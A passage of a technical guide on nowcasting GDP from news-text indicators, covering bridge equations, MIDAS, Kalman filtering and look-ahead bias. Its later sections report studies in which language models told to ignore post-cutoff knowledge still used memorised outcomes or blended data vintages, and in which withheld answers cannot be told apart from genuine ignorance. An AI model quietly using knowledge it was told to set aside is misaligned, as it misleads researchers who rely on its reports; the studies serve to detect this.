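With a monthly indicator, the auxiliary model is usually an autoregression:

$$x_m = \rho_0 + \rho_1 x_{m-1} + \dots + \rho_p x_{m-p} + u_m$$

where $x_m$ is the indicator in month $m$. The bridge equation is

$$y_q = \alpha + \lambda y_{q-1} + \beta_0 \bar x_q + \beta_1 \bar x_{q-1} + \dots + \varepsilon_q$$

where $y_q$ is GDP growth and $\bar x_q$ is the indicator's average over the quarter. Ordinary least squares estimates both equations. The auxiliary model uses every month up to the latest, but the bridge equation uses only quarters for which GDP and all three months of the indicator are available. Schumacher allowed up to twelve lags in the first equation and four in the second, and chose between them with the BIC.

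Past growth enters the equation through $\lambda y_{q-1}$. On 17 December, $y_{q-1}$ is known because BEA has already published third-quarter growth. Earlier in a quarter, the previous quarter's figure may still be missing. In April, for example, a forecaster of euro-area growth has no first-quarter GDP, so they must first nowcast that quarter and then use the result as if it were data when nowcasting the second. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, an error of 0.5 percentage points in the first-quarter nowcast shifts the second-quarter nowcast by 0.1 percentage points.

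In *Nowcasting*, Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007) left out past growth because their equation's errors showed almost no autocorrelation. Their factors came from about 200 US series, many of which move slowly, as GDP does. A text factor with little autocorrelation is less likely to capture GDP's persistence, so a forecaster who has only text data should keep past growth in the equation unless the BIC rejects it.

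### A worked nowcast

Suppose that the text factor read −1.0 in October and −1.6 in November, and that the monthly autoregression has a coefficient of 0.5 and no constant. The prediction for December is 0.5 × −1.6 = −0.8, and the quarterly mean is (−1.0 − 1.6 − 0.8)/3 = −1.13. Suppose also that the bridge equation, in per cent per quarter, is

$$\text{growth} = 0.3 + 0.4 \times \text{mean}.$$

The nowcast is then 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15%. If the December value turns out to be −0.2, the mean rises to −0.93 and the nowcast to −0.07%. The table also shows the nowcast from the end of October, when two months were missing.

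| Date of the nowcast | Factor readings | Predicted readings | Quarterly mean | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of October | −1.0 | −0.5, −0.25 | −0.58 | 0.07% |
| End of November | −1.0, −1.6 | −0.8 | −1.13 | −0.15% |
| End of December | −1.0, −1.6, −0.2 | none | −0.93 | −0.07% |

The nowcast changes only when a reading differs from its prediction. November's reading was 1.1 below its prediction and lowered the nowcast by 0.22, or 0.20 per unit of difference. December's reading was 0.6 above its prediction and raised the nowcast by 0.08, or 0.13 per unit. A surprise in November has a larger effect per unit because it also changes the prediction for December.

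Missing months add less uncertainty to the nowcast than the loose relationship between news and growth, which remains even when the quarter's news is complete. If the factor has a variance of one and the bridge equation's own errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, one missing month increases the nowcast's error variance by 5%, two by 17%, and three by 34%.

### Filling the ragged edge

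A text-only panel has almost no ragged edge, because every series ends on the same day. The ragged edge appears when the forecaster adds official series. The easiest response is to cut the panel at the last month for which every series is available, but that discards the most recent news, which was the main reason for using text.

Several simple rules can fill the gaps instead. The next table applies four of them to December in the example. Its last three columns show each rule's average squared error, divided by the indicator's variance, for indicators with different monthly autocorrelations.

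| Rule for the missing month | Value | Nowcast | Autocorrelation 0.2 | Autocorrelation 0.5 | Autocorrelation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run mean | 0 | −0.05% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Autoregression | −0.8 | −0.15% | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Mean of the quarter so far | −1.3 | −0.22% | 1.36 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Latest reading | −1.6 | −0.26% | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The autoregression has the smallest error in every column, as it must when the indicator follows an autoregression. For a persistent indicator, repeating the latest reading is almost as good. Burri filled in missing values of the KOF Economic Barometer, a monthly composite indicator for Switzerland, with its mean for the quarter so far, which is reasonable for a slow-moving series. The same rule would work poorly for most raw text indicators. When the autocorrelation is 0.2, it is worse than assuming that the indicator returns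 to its normal level immediately.

The choice of rule for filling in missing days matters most early in the quarter, when more days are missing. On 17 December, 15 of the 92 days are missing, so an error of one standard deviation in the filled values would move the nowcast by 15/92 × 0.4 = 0.07 percentage points. On 20 October, with 73 days missing, the same error would move it by 0.32 percentage points.

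With a large panel, the forecaster can fill the gaps in each series with a separate autoregression before extracting the factors. The forecaster can also shift late series forward, so that October's industrial production is in the same row as December's news, or use the EM algorithm, which fills gaps with values estimated from the factors. Barhoumi and colleagues tried all three methods with principal components and found small differences on average, with a slight advantage for separate autoregressions.

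The Kalman filter uses more of the available information. It predicts the factor from its own past, then corrects the prediction with whichever indicators have arrived. A related calculation, the Kalman smoother, also revises the estimates for earlier months. Giannone and colleagues applied it in two stages:

1. Cut the panel at the date of the least timely series, extract principal components, and use them to estimate the loadings and the equation for the factors' own movement.
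2. Run the Kalman smoother over the full, ragged panel with these estimates. Assign an infinite noise variance to every missing value, which gives it a weight of zero.

Suppose the prediction for December is again −0.8, the December indicators average −0.2 when converted to the factor's scale, and each indicator's noise has the same variance as the prediction error. With one indicator, the filter weights the indicator and the prediction equally, so the estimate is −0.5. With ten, the indicators get 10/11 of the weight, and the estimate is about −0.25. With none, the estimate stays at −0.8, as in the simple bridge.

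These weights assume that the noise is unrelated across indicators. With 200 text indicators, the filter would give the news 99.5% of the weight. If the noise in any two indicators has a correlation of 0.1, the right weight is about 90%. The error in the estimate is modest, but the filter would greatly overstate how precisely it measures the factor.

Barhoumi and colleagues found that factors from the Kalman filter gave the most accurate forecasts for the euro area as a whole and for four of the six member countries they compared. For the euro area, the errors were 25% smaller than those of a constant-growth forecast. The advantage over ordinary principal components disappeared in forecasts of the following quarter, for which the latest data matter less.

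### One factor, many equations or a few indicators

A forecaster can use a large panel by bridging with a factor, as Giannone and colleagues did. Other options include fitting a bridge equation to each indicator and averaging the nowcasts, or keeping only a few indicators.

Averaging the nowcasts from single-indicator equations is robust, because one bad equation among 200 can do little harm, but the average reacts too weakly when the indicators are noisy. Noise pulls the slope of each equation towards zero, and averaging removes the noise without restoring the slope. Suppose that 200 standardised indicators have correlations of 0.2 with one another and all have the same correlation with growth. If they all fall by one standard deviation, the average of the 200 nowcasts falls only 20% as far as a nowcast from a bridge equation on their mean. With correlations of 0.5 with one another, which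 are more typical of closely related official series, it falls half as far. Averaging therefore suits text indicators less well than business surveys, especially in a downturn, when the agreement among many noisy indicators is the useful information.

The evidence from official data and surveys mostly favours factors. In Barhoumi and colleagues' comparison for 2000 to 2005, factor models were more accurate than averaged bridge equations almost everywhere except in the Netherlands. They judged the difference significant because, if two models were equally good, a given one would have a 6% chance of winning in at least six of seven datasets. That figure understates the role of luck, because the datasets were the euro area and six of its members, which share most of their booms and slumps. In *Short-term forecasts of euro area GDP growth*, Angelini, Camba-Mendez and colleagues (2011) also found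 factors more accurate than traditional bridge equations.

Giannone and colleagues tested their model on US growth from 1995 to 2004, updating it after each block of data releases. During the first month of a quarter, it was less accurate than a forecast of constant growth. It became more accurate than that forecast only after the employment report in the second month, which contained the first hard data about the quarter. A business survey from the Philadelphia Federal Reserve also reduced the errors substantially because it was the first release about the current month. Industrial production data came later and added almost no information beyond the earlier releases.

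Selecting a few indicators can improve on averaging them all. *The Role of Targeted Predictors for Nowcasting GDP with Bridge Models* tested this on euro-area growth between 2005 and 2013, using statistical algorithms to choose indicators by their relation to GDP. The selected indicators gave better nowcasts, especially in crises. Using too few indicators left out relevant information, but beyond a certain number each addition made the nowcasts worse. Barhoumi and colleagues found a slight gain when they averaged only the indicators that central-bank experts considered important.

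For text, having experts choose the indicators is safer than choosing them statistically, because a statistical screen of 200 news topics will select some by chance. A good compromise is to use a factor from the merged subject series in the bridge equation and check its forecast against the average forecast from the single-indicator bridge equations.

### Weights inside the quarter

The bridge equations above weight every month in the quarter equally. This is natural if the tone of the news tracks the level of activity relative to normal, because a quarter's GDP is the sum of three months' output.

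If tone instead tracks monthly growth, the weights should differ. Growth in October raises output in all three months of the quarter, while growth in December raises only December's output. August and September also matter because they determine the level from which the quarter starts. Schumacher gives a rule for converting monthly growth rates into quarterly growth that weights the months from August to December in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, so October's news counts three times as much as December's. If journalists mostly describe how business has gone over the past few months, however, the December reading should get the largest weight.

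Mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) lets the data choose. It regresses growth directly on the individual readings available at the forecast date:

$$y_q = \alpha + \lambda y_{q-1} + \beta \sum_{k=0}^{K} b(k;\theta)\,x_{d-k} + \varepsilon_q$$

Here $x_d$ is the latest reading and $k$ counts back from it in months or days. The usual weights follow the exponential Almon formula,

$$b(k;\theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta_1 k + \theta_2 k^2)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}\exp(\theta_1 j + \theta_2 j^2)}$$

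so two parameters determine all the weights, which add up to one. The table applies three versions to the completed quarter in the example and, for comparison, keeps the coefficients of 0.3 and 0.4.

| $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ | December | November | October | Weighted reading | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (flat) | 33% | 33% | 33% | −0.93 | −0.07% |
| −1, 0 (declining) | 67% | 24% | 9% | −0.61 | 0.05% |
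| 1, −0.5 (hump-shaped) | 27% | 45% | 27% | −1.05 | −0.12% |

The same three readings can thus imply a small contraction or a small expansion, and 100 quarters of data may be too few to estimate $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ precisely enough to tell which.

Standard MIDAS needs no auxiliary model, because it makes direct forecasts. On 17 December, the forecaster would regress growth in each past quarter on the news available by the same point in that quarter, to estimate how well 77 days of news predict growth over the full 92-day quarter. This requires a new regression for each forecast date, and Burri re-estimated the model every day.

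Unrestricted MIDAS drops the formula and gives each reading its own coefficient. In the worked example, the bridge nowcast at the end of November is equivalent to

$$\text{growth} = 0.3 + 0.13 \times \text{October} + 0.20 \times \text{November}$$

because November also serves to predict December. Unrestricted MIDAS would estimate these two coefficients freely. If the auxiliary model is right, that wastes data on numbers the forecaster could have calculated. If it is wrong, the free estimates can correct the mistake.

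With monthly data, unrestricted MIDAS adds a tolerable amount of estimation error. Twelve months of an indicator require twelve coefficients, compared with four in a bridge equation that uses the same months and three in exponential Almon MIDAS. Under the formula of Belkin and colleagues, twelve coefficients add about 14% to the error variance with 100 quarters, and three or four add 3% to 4%. Unrestricted MIDAS is unworkable with daily news. Burri used 120 working days of the text factor, which would require more coefficients than there were quarters in the sample. The Almon formula reduced the whole model to five parameters, but the computer still has to search for the best weights by trial and error. When Burri allowed separate weights for the current and the previous quarter, the search sometimes did not converge, and the forecasts got worse.

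Schumacher also describes an iterative MIDAS, which fills in the missing readings with an auxiliary model, as a bridge equation does, and then weights them with the Almon formula. It is the natural choice when the auxiliary model is good but equal weights are doubtful. It also helps explain why the bridge equation and standard MIDAS give different results. Its results differ from the bridge equation's mainly because of the weights, and from standard MIDAS's mainly because standard MIDAS forecasts directly.

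### How the methods compare in practice

Schumacher compared the methods on euro-area growth with 71 monthly indicators, none of them from text, and estimated each model on eight years of data at a time. The table shows mean squared errors, relative to an autoregression, for nowcasts made in the last month of each quarter. For each type of model, it gives the error of the median single-indicator model and the error of the average of all the nowcasts. "Leads" means that the regression itself includes indicator readings from after the last quarter with published GDP.

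| Method | Median model, 2008–09 | Median model, 2010–13 | Averaged nowcasts, 2008–09 | Averaged nowcasts, 2010–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge equation | 0.68 | 1.75 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| MIDAS | 0.68 | 1.25 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Iterative MIDAS with leads | 0.69 | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Iterative MIDAS without leads | 0.67 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

During the financial crisis, the methods were almost equally accurate. Afterwards, the median model of every type was less accurate than the autoregression, mostly because the autoregression's mean squared error had fallen from 2.26 to 0.10. The median bridge equation did worst in those years, but the average of all the bridge nowcasts did best, with a relative RMSE of 0.72. The individual bridge equations evidently made large errors that mostly cancelled out when averaged.

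The choice of indicator mattered more than the choice of method. Industrial production worked best in a bridge equation, while the purchasing managers' index for manufacturing worked best in MIDAS or iterative MIDAS. Unrestricted MIDAS was usually worse than the Almon version for single indicators, probably because the samples were short. These rankings are based on eight quarters in the first period and sixteen in the second, so small differences mean little.

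Flexible weights should help more with daily text than with monthly surveys, because the latest days can differ more from the earliest. Burri found a small advantage for iterative MIDAS with the Swiss text factor. An equal-weight bridge is still a sensible starting point, because it has fewer parameters and no convergence problems. Switching to iterative MIDAS makes sense only if it does better over many test quarters.

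The forecaster can use factors in any of these regressions. *Factor nowcasting of German GDP with ragged-edge data* (Marcellino and Schumacher, 2007) compares ways of estimating factors from a large, ragged German dataset by using the factors in MIDAS regressions.

### Mixed-frequency dynamic factor models

A mixed-frequency dynamic factor model replaces the separate steps with one system. It treats GDP as a monthly series that the statistical office reveals only once a quarter. With one factor that tracks monthly growth, the system is

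$$x_{im} = \lambda_i f_m + e_{im}, \qquad f_m = \gamma f_{m-1} + \eta_m$$

$$y_q = \mu + \lambda_y\left(\tfrac{1}{3}f_m + \tfrac{2}{3}f_{m-1} + f_{m-2} + \tfrac{2}{3}f_{m-3} + \tfrac{1}{3}f_{m-4}\right) + e_q$$

where $m$ is the last month of quarter $q$. The weights are the 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 pattern divided by three. The Kalman filter treats GDP in the other months as missing, in the same way as an indicator that has not arrived yet.

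Because GDP is part of the system, it helps determine the factor, whereas a two-step bridge estimates the factor from the indicators alone. The system also handles weekly or daily series, produces an interval with every nowcast, and splits each revision into the contributions of individual data releases. Each contribution is the surprise in a release multiplied by that release's weight, just as December's surprise of 0.6 raised the nowcast by 0.08 in the worked example. Thorsrud estimated a daily model of this kind with news topics.

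All this depends on describing the whole system correctly. A bridge equation needs a good forecast of one factor, while the larger model also needs the right loadings, dynamics and noise variances for every series, and a mistake in one part can affect the rest. The larger model should do best when many series arrive at different times and their relationships are stable, and worst after a structural change. The ECB (2020) reported that both its bridge equations and its large mixed-frequency factor models made large errors in the global financial crisis and predicted too much growth afterwards. The problems were worse for the factor models. One cause was that the data covered services poorly while industry's share of the economy was shrinking.

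The ECB's present system combines the two approaches. According to Eraslan and colleagues, its auxiliary models, which are small mixed-frequency factor models and vector autoregressions, forecast output in industry, services and construction. Two bridge equations then use these forecasts to predict GDP growth. The auxiliary models let the size of typical shocks vary over time, so that an extreme quarter has less influence on the estimates. The new system was more accurate than the old one from 2022 to mid-2025, but less accurate before the pandemic. The ECB's published projections, which include staff judgement, were more accurate than either.

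A forecaster with only one text factor and GDP has little need for the full system, which becomes worthwhile once the panel also includes surveys and hard data with different publication lags.

### Where bridge nowcasts go wrong

Auxiliary forecasts often return to the mean too quickly. Suppose that half the variance of a daily text indicator is signal and half is noise, and that the signal has an autocorrelation of 0.99 from one day to the next. The noise reduces the indicator's own autocorrelation to about 0.5, so a one-lag autoregression predicts that today's deviation from the mean will shrink to a thousandth of its size in ten days. The forecast should retain 45% of the deviation, because half the variance is signal and the signal hardly changes in ten days. Even in a deepening recession, the nowcast would therefore be based on normal news for the rest of the quarter. Adding lags helps,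 as does forecasting weekly or monthly averages, which contain less noise.

Equal weights are a problem when forecasting the next quarter because they ignore the order of the monthly readings. Factor readings of −3, 0 and 0 from October to December have the same mean as readings of 0, 0 and −3, but in the first case a scare has passed and in the second it has just begun. A regression of first-quarter growth on the fourth-quarter mean gives the same forecast for both. It is better to forecast the monthly factor through the new quarter. With an autoregressive coefficient of 0.5, the first sequence implies a first-quarter mean of zero and the second a mean of −0.88. The lower mean reduces the growth forecast by 0.35 percentage points in the example.

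Seasonal patterns can also bias an auxiliary model's forecasts. The days missing on 17 December include the Christmas holidays, when newspapers publish fewer articles. If they publish half the usual number in the last eight days of the year, a quarterly count of recession words will end up about 4% below a forecast that ignores the holidays. The problem is larger at the end of August, because an autoregression may carry a summer lull into September. Dividing by the number of articles removes the effect of volume, but not the effect of seasonal subjects such as Christmas shopping or annual budgets. For those, the forecaster can compare each week with the same week in earlier years.

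Eraslan and colleagues note that the extreme swings of the pandemic disrupted seasonal patterns and may have distorted seasonally adjusted data. They also found that surveys had become a weaker and less stable guide to economic activity in recent years. Text indicators could become less reliable too if, for example, newspapers cover politics more and factories less.

A permanent shift in the archive is harder to notice. If a new publisher or editor lowers the average tone by half a standard deviation, the bridge equation lowers every later nowcast by 0.2 percentage points, although the economy has not changed. The auxiliary model's errors provide a partial warning. A sound model should err in both directions, so a long run of readings below its predictions means either the economy or the newspaper has changed. Comparing the factor with one from a second archive can help tell which.

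## Keeping later information out of the test

Look-ahead bias arises when an out-of-sample test uses information that nobody had at the forecast date. A simulated forecast for December 2007 might use a GDP figure published in 2009, a word list compiled after the financial crisis, or a language model whose training text describes the crisis. Re-estimating the regression at each forecast date doesn't remove this bias, because much of the later information enters when the researcher builds the indicators, before the regression is estimated.

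### Revised official data

Estimates of US GDP growth change a lot after their first release. Carriero and colleagues cite an average absolute revision of more than one percentage point at an annual rate. In the first section's example, switching from the October to the November vintage raised the autoregression's forecast from 2.5% to 2.8%.

The remedy is to use vintages. ALFRED, an archive at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, stores them for US data. Ellingsen and colleagues took both GDP and the monthly indicators from it, so each simulated forecast used only the figures available at the end of the month in which it was made. When an early vintage lacked a series, they used the first later vintage that contained it and removed the months that had not yet been published at the time of the forecast. The remaining figures could still include later revisions.

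News is not revised in this way, so a test on revised data tends to favour models that compete with text, such as one that uses revised industrial production. Text can also arrive late. New articles reach the Swiss archive of Beck and colleagues about two business days after publication, so a forecast dated 17 December should use only articles published by the 15th. Websites also update their articles, and an archive that keeps only the last version would put later facts under an earlier date. In *Making text count*, Kalamara, Turrell and colleagues (2019) excluded updates of earlier articles in three British newspapers.

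### Averages, factors and smoothing

Standardising an indicator over the full sample uses a mean and a standard deviation that nobody could have calculated earlier. Kalamara and colleagues replace them with values that depend on the date:

$$x_t \;\rightarrow\; \frac{x_t - \mu(x_0,\dots,x_t)}{\sigma(x_0,\dots,x_t)}$$

Standardising an indicator over the full sample is harmless in an ordinary regression on that indicator alone, because the coefficients offset any fixed change of units. It matters when the next step extracts factors or penalises large coefficients. Suppose that the share of news about epidemics has a standard deviation of 1 until 2019 and of 5 over a sample that includes 2020. Full-sample standardising shrinks its variance before 2020 to 4% of what a forecaster would have used then. The series therefore has almost no weight in the early factors. It was mostly noise in those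 years, but no one could have known that at the time.

Extracting factors once from the whole panel has a similar effect. A topic that began to move with the business cycle only in 2008 gets a large weight in the factor for 2005. This usually does limited damage with principal components, because their weights don't depend on GDP, but the risk is far greater with targeted factors, whose weights are fitted to GDP growth. The partial least squares factor from 200 indicators of pure noise fits two thirds of the variance of growth over 100 quarters. If its weights came from all 100 quarters, it would do about as well in a test on the last 40, with an RMSE about 0.6 times that of a constant-growth forecast.

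Two-sided smoothing puts later information into earlier readings more directly. A 61-day average centred on 1 September 2008 runs to 1 October, and 17 of those days fall on or after the failure of Lehman Brothers on 15 September. If the tone of the news dropped that day and stayed low, 28% of the drop would already appear in the reading for 1 September. Averaging only past days avoids this. Seasonal adjustment and the Kalman smoother also use data from both before and after each date, so the researcher has to rerun them for each forecast date, using only the data up to that date. The latest values will then be less accurate, as they were for forecasters at the time.

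### Words and topics chosen with hindsight

Researchers usually drop words that are very rare or very common in the archive. Kalamara and colleagues point out that "sub-prime" may pass such a filter on the whole archive but would be far less likely to pass on text from before 2007. Including the term from the start of the test therefore relies on hindsight and makes the model appear to have predicted the crisis. Reapplying the filter at each date solves this, but "sub-prime" then joins the panel with almost no history for estimating its effect. Kalamara and colleagues instead chose their terms without consulting the newspaper text.

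Dictionaries carry the same risk. A list that contains "dodd-frank" or "bank stress test" will track the aftermath of the crisis well, but nobody would have written it in 2006. Using only lists that existed before the test begins avoids this problem, though they will miss newer vocabulary. Even Kalamara and colleagues did not limit themselves to such lists. The best of the existing methods in their comparison was a list of financial-stability terms from 2017, and their newspapers cover 1990 to 2019.

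Word weights can leak too. A common scheme, term frequency–inverse document frequency (tf-idf), adjusts a word's count in an article for how many articles in the archive contain it. That second number depends on the future. Kalamara and colleagues use only the articles of the same day:

$$\text{tf-idf}_t(a) = \frac{\ln\bigl(1 + \text{tf}(a)\bigr)}{\ln\bigl(1 + N_t/n_t\bigr)}$$

Here $\text{tf}(a)$ is the term's frequency in article $a$, $N_t$ is the number of articles that day, and $n_t$ is the number that contain the term. Their newspapers supply about 50 relevant articles a day. One mention of "uncertain" scores 0.63 if half of the day's articles use the word and 0.21 if only two do. Unlike the usual form, this one gives a word more weight when it is widespread. The weight uses no later information, but it is noisy because it is based on so few articles.

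If a topic model is estimated on the whole archive, its topics partly reflect events after the forecast date. Ellingsen and colleagues avoided this by estimating theirs only on an initial training sample. Their archive starts in 1985 and their test covers more than two decades up to 2020, so the topics' word lists come from the 1980s and 1990s. The topics therefore become outdated during the test. The model has no topic for social media or cryptocurrencies, and it divides news about the 2020 pandemic among old topics such as health care and fear.

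The alternative is to re-estimate the topics as new articles arrive. Kalamara and colleagues reject this because it takes too much computing and because the same topics may not reappear. Topic 12 might be oil in one run and shipping in the next, so it couldn't provide a continuous oil series. A forecaster who needs only factors can avoid this problem by recalculating the whole history of topic shares with the new model, then extracting the factors and fitting the regression again. Each forecast then uses one consistent set of topics, so there is no need to match topics between runs. Re-estimating every few years would keep the computing manageable, though the topics would still become outdated between updates.

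Fitting a model to later data and applying it to earlier years is fine for explaining the past but not for testing forecasts. Beck and colleagues grouped their articles into clusters this way, fitting them to November 2025 and applying them to earlier years to interpret their indicator. If the clusters were used as predictors in a simulated forecast for 2008, they would give it information that was not available then.

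### Choices made after seeing the results

Some hindsight enters through the researcher's decisions. Beck and colleagues preferred full-length training articles to short statements because the indicator improved. If they judged improvement by how closely the indicator matched GDP, their choice used the outcomes they later tried to forecast. Similarly, a researcher who decides in 2015 to build an index of bank stress draws on knowledge of the 2008 crisis, even if every calculation uses only data available at each forecast date.

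Trying many versions of a model raises the chance that a useless one will look significant. If 36 useless models were independent and each had a 5% chance of looking significant, there would be an 84% chance that at least one did. Real variants share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. The researcher can set aside the last few years of data until the design is final, but this leaves fewer quarters for development. Reporting every version has no such drawback and tells the reader more than reporting only the best one.

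### What language models recall

A language model creates a form of look-ahead bias that careful dating of the data cannot remove, because the model that scores an article may have been trained on text written after it. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a 2007 article about housing. The article contains only what people knew in 2007, and a model trained on text up to then might label it optimistic, but a model whose training text covers 2008 might label it negative.

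They measured how much GPT-4o had memorised by giving it the name of a variable and a date and asking for the value. For GDP and inflation, they asked for the earliest published estimate. The model's training data end in October 2023. The table shows its average absolute errors in percentage points.

| | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 |
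| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The second column covers only 17 months, or six quarters for GDP, but the errors in the first are too small to come from real forecasts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also showed the model undated front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal*, about nine at a time. It named the right year for 98% of the days before its cutoff and the right month for 90%, so leaving out the date does not hide the period from the model. The same problem could affect the indicators of Kwon and colleagues, who had language models label articles from the same newspaper.

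Researchers often tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues put this instruction in GPT-4o's system prompt (the general instructions that precede a question), with a cutoff of 2010. The model still placed GDP growth on the correct side of 2.5% in 98% of the later quarters. When they repeated the instruction in the question itself, the model refused to answer for 38 of 51 quarters, and its accuracy on the rest fell to 69%. They argue that even this proves little, because a model that withholds a memorised answer gives the same output as one that cannot use it.

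Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, measured the errors that Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes when it recalls US data. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 1.07 for annualised quarterly GDP growth. The model also blends vintages. When asked for the first published GDP figure, it gave answers that behaved like a weighted average, with about two thirds of the weight on the first figure and one third on the revised one. A "real-time" forecast from such a model therefore draws partly on revisions that were published later.

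They also tested whether the model's estimate of growth in one quarter reflects growth in the next. They told the model not to use later data, then compared its errors with the surprise in the following quarter's growth (the outcome minus the median professional forecast). For 1990 to 2024 without 2020, an upward surprise of one percentage point raised the model's estimate of the previous quarter by 0.16 points. They call the evidence preliminary because the effect appeared only after they controlled for current and past growth and the professional forecast, and did not appear over the full period from 1960.

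Language models also make errors about when data were released. For each day in 60 weeks from January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked a model ten times which month's figure was the latest available for each of 13 indicators. For any single indicator, the model usually named an unpublished figure on fewer than 7% of days. But the errors fell on different days for different indicators, so at least one indicator was wrong on 20% of days. A forecast that relied on the model for release dates would have a faulty ragged edge on those days.

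Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, devised a test that does not require outcome data. For example, they gave a model the US interest rate, GDP growth and inflation for May 2005, told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and asked for the interest rate a year later. They repeated the request with the same numbers but dated it February 2030. If a model follows the instruction, its range of forecasts should be the same for both dates. They compared 100 forecasts of each kind for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. None of the three models they tested (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) passed.

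A model might react to the year 2030 for some other reason, such as its association with science fiction. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore moved the cutoff to August 2025, close to the models' release dates, and varied the future date up to 2035. The forecasts mostly changed much less, which makes leakage the more likely explanation. The test does not measure how much the leak improves accuracy. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* addresses that more directly by statistically testing whether a forecast's apparent predictive power comes from memorised outcomes.

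Eliseev and Seleznev describe a second problem, which they call context bias. For a date inside its training data, a model has been trained on speeches, policy documents and commentary that aren't in the prompt. It has no such material for next month, so its past accuracy would overstate its future accuracy even if it used no later facts.

### Is scoring tone as risky as forecasting?

Most of these experiments have the model produce numbers. A text indicator needs only a judgement of each article, so a memorised GDP figure has less scope to affect it. But later knowledge can still influence the judgement. Crane and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model read earnings calls from before the pandemic and sometimes listed Covid among the risks. Averaging over many articles doesn't remove this bias. If the model scores every housing article from 2007 a little too low, the average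 will be too low as well.

Embeddings seem less likely to leak later information because the model produces no answer, and the evidence that they do leak it is weaker than it looks. Lopez-Lira and colleagues computed embeddings of unfinished sentences that gave the quarter and a phrase such as "US GDP growth rate was", then predicted the missing value with a regression fitted to the previous five years. Predicted and actual values had a correlation of 0.89 for inflation and 0.93 for unemployment, compared with 0.33 and 0.39 for a five-year moving average. GDP growth showed no sign of memorisation. Embeddings of the date alone did almost as well, which suggests that the results may not come from memory. Neighbouring dates have similar embeddings, so the regression can predict something close to the latest values, which works for slow-moving series like unemployment but not for quarterly GDP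 growth. The last known value would therefore have been a more informative benchmark than a five-year average.

Beck and colleagues checked their own indicator for leakage. They had trained its tone classifier on synthetic articles written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data run to April 2024, so they retrained it on 256 real articles from 2012. The new indicator had a correlation of 0.96 with the old one. This is reassuring about the wording of the synthetic articles, but later information could still have entered in other ways. They picked the 2012 articles by their scores from the original classifier, and both versions use the same recent embedding network. Articles from 2012 also come after the financial crisis, which is part of the test period. Training on human-labelled articles from before 2008 would have been a stronger check.

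### What the defences cost

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) argue in *Large Language Models* that economists can manage leakage through their choice of model and research design. There are four main ways to try this.

**Masking** removes names, dates and numbers from a text so that the model can't recognise the event. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked earnings calls, and GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Across large companies, it identified the company in 66% of calls and the year in 45%. From single masked headlines about the largest companies, it identified the company only 7.5% of the time, barely better than always guessing the company with the most headlines (7.0%). Masking therefore suits short texts about firms, but it suits economic news poorly. If an article describes a central bank cutting its rate to zero after a bank failure,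 those facts reveal the date, and removing them removes the signal. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also cite a study in which masked text kept much the same sentiment as the original, so tone scores may depend less on recognition than their own results suggest.

**Testing after the training cutoff.** Testing only on quarters after the model's training cutoff keeps later information out, but it leaves few quarters to test on. GPT-4o's cutoff leaves twelve quarters of published GDP, up to the third quarter of 2026. A model no better than the benchmark would still beat it in at least eight of those twelve quarters 19% of the time. Some papers report a long test before the cutoff and add a few later quarters as a robustness check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that such a small sample usually can't distinguish skill from memory. The cutoff date is also vague, and Eliseev and Seleznev advise counting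 from the model's release date instead.

Several groups have trained series of language models, each on text up to a given year, which keeps later information out of the training data. According to Eliseev and Seleznev, however, these models are several orders of magnitude smaller than current ones. That makes them unsuitable for complex reasoning about the economy. Size matters less for measuring tone, and the embedding network that Beck and colleagues use for this has only 570 million parameters. A small network trained this way is probably the best available option for a long historical test of a text indicator.

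Carriero and colleagues did something similar for numerical data. They trained their one-million-parameter network first on about ten million artificial series, then on artificial series from standard economic models fitted to the data vintage available at each forecast date. No actual outcome from after the forecast date enters the network. The first stage takes about a day on one graphics card, and each update takes nine minutes. The method does not work for news, because a network must be trained on real text to process language.

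Testing forecasts live, by recording them before the outcome exists, rules out every form of leakage. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four language models with web search estimate 16 US indicators every hour until the official release. Over six months, the models were broadly comparable in accuracy to professional forecasters, with large differences between indicators. When the models kept running after a release, their estimates jumped to the official figure, so a historical test with web search switched on would not measure forecasting ability. Live testing is slow, since six months yields only about two GDP figures, but a forecaster can start today by saving each day's indicator and never recalculating it.

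### A check for published results

A reader can check any published forecasting result for later information by picking one simulated forecast, preferably from just before or during a crisis, and dating everything that went into it. The table does this for a simulated forecast from December 2008 that uses the Swiss indicator of Beck and colleagues.

| Ingredient | Where it comes from | Available in December 2008? |
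|---|---|---|
| News articles | Articles up to that date | Yes |
| Regression coefficients | Quarters up to that date | Yes |
| GDP growth | Revised figures | No |
| Filter for economic articles | Articles from the 1999–2025 archive | No |
| Embeddings | Neural network from the 2020s | No |
| Tone classifier | Synthetic articles by a model with training data to April 2024 | No |

If an ingredient was not available at the forecast date, the result may still hold, so the next step is to check whether the ingredient could carry information about the outcome. The filter that separates business news from sport probably carries little. Revised GDP figures affect both the autoregression and the model with news. The embeddings and the tone classifier deserve the most suspicion because they determine whether an article from 2008 counts as good or bad news.

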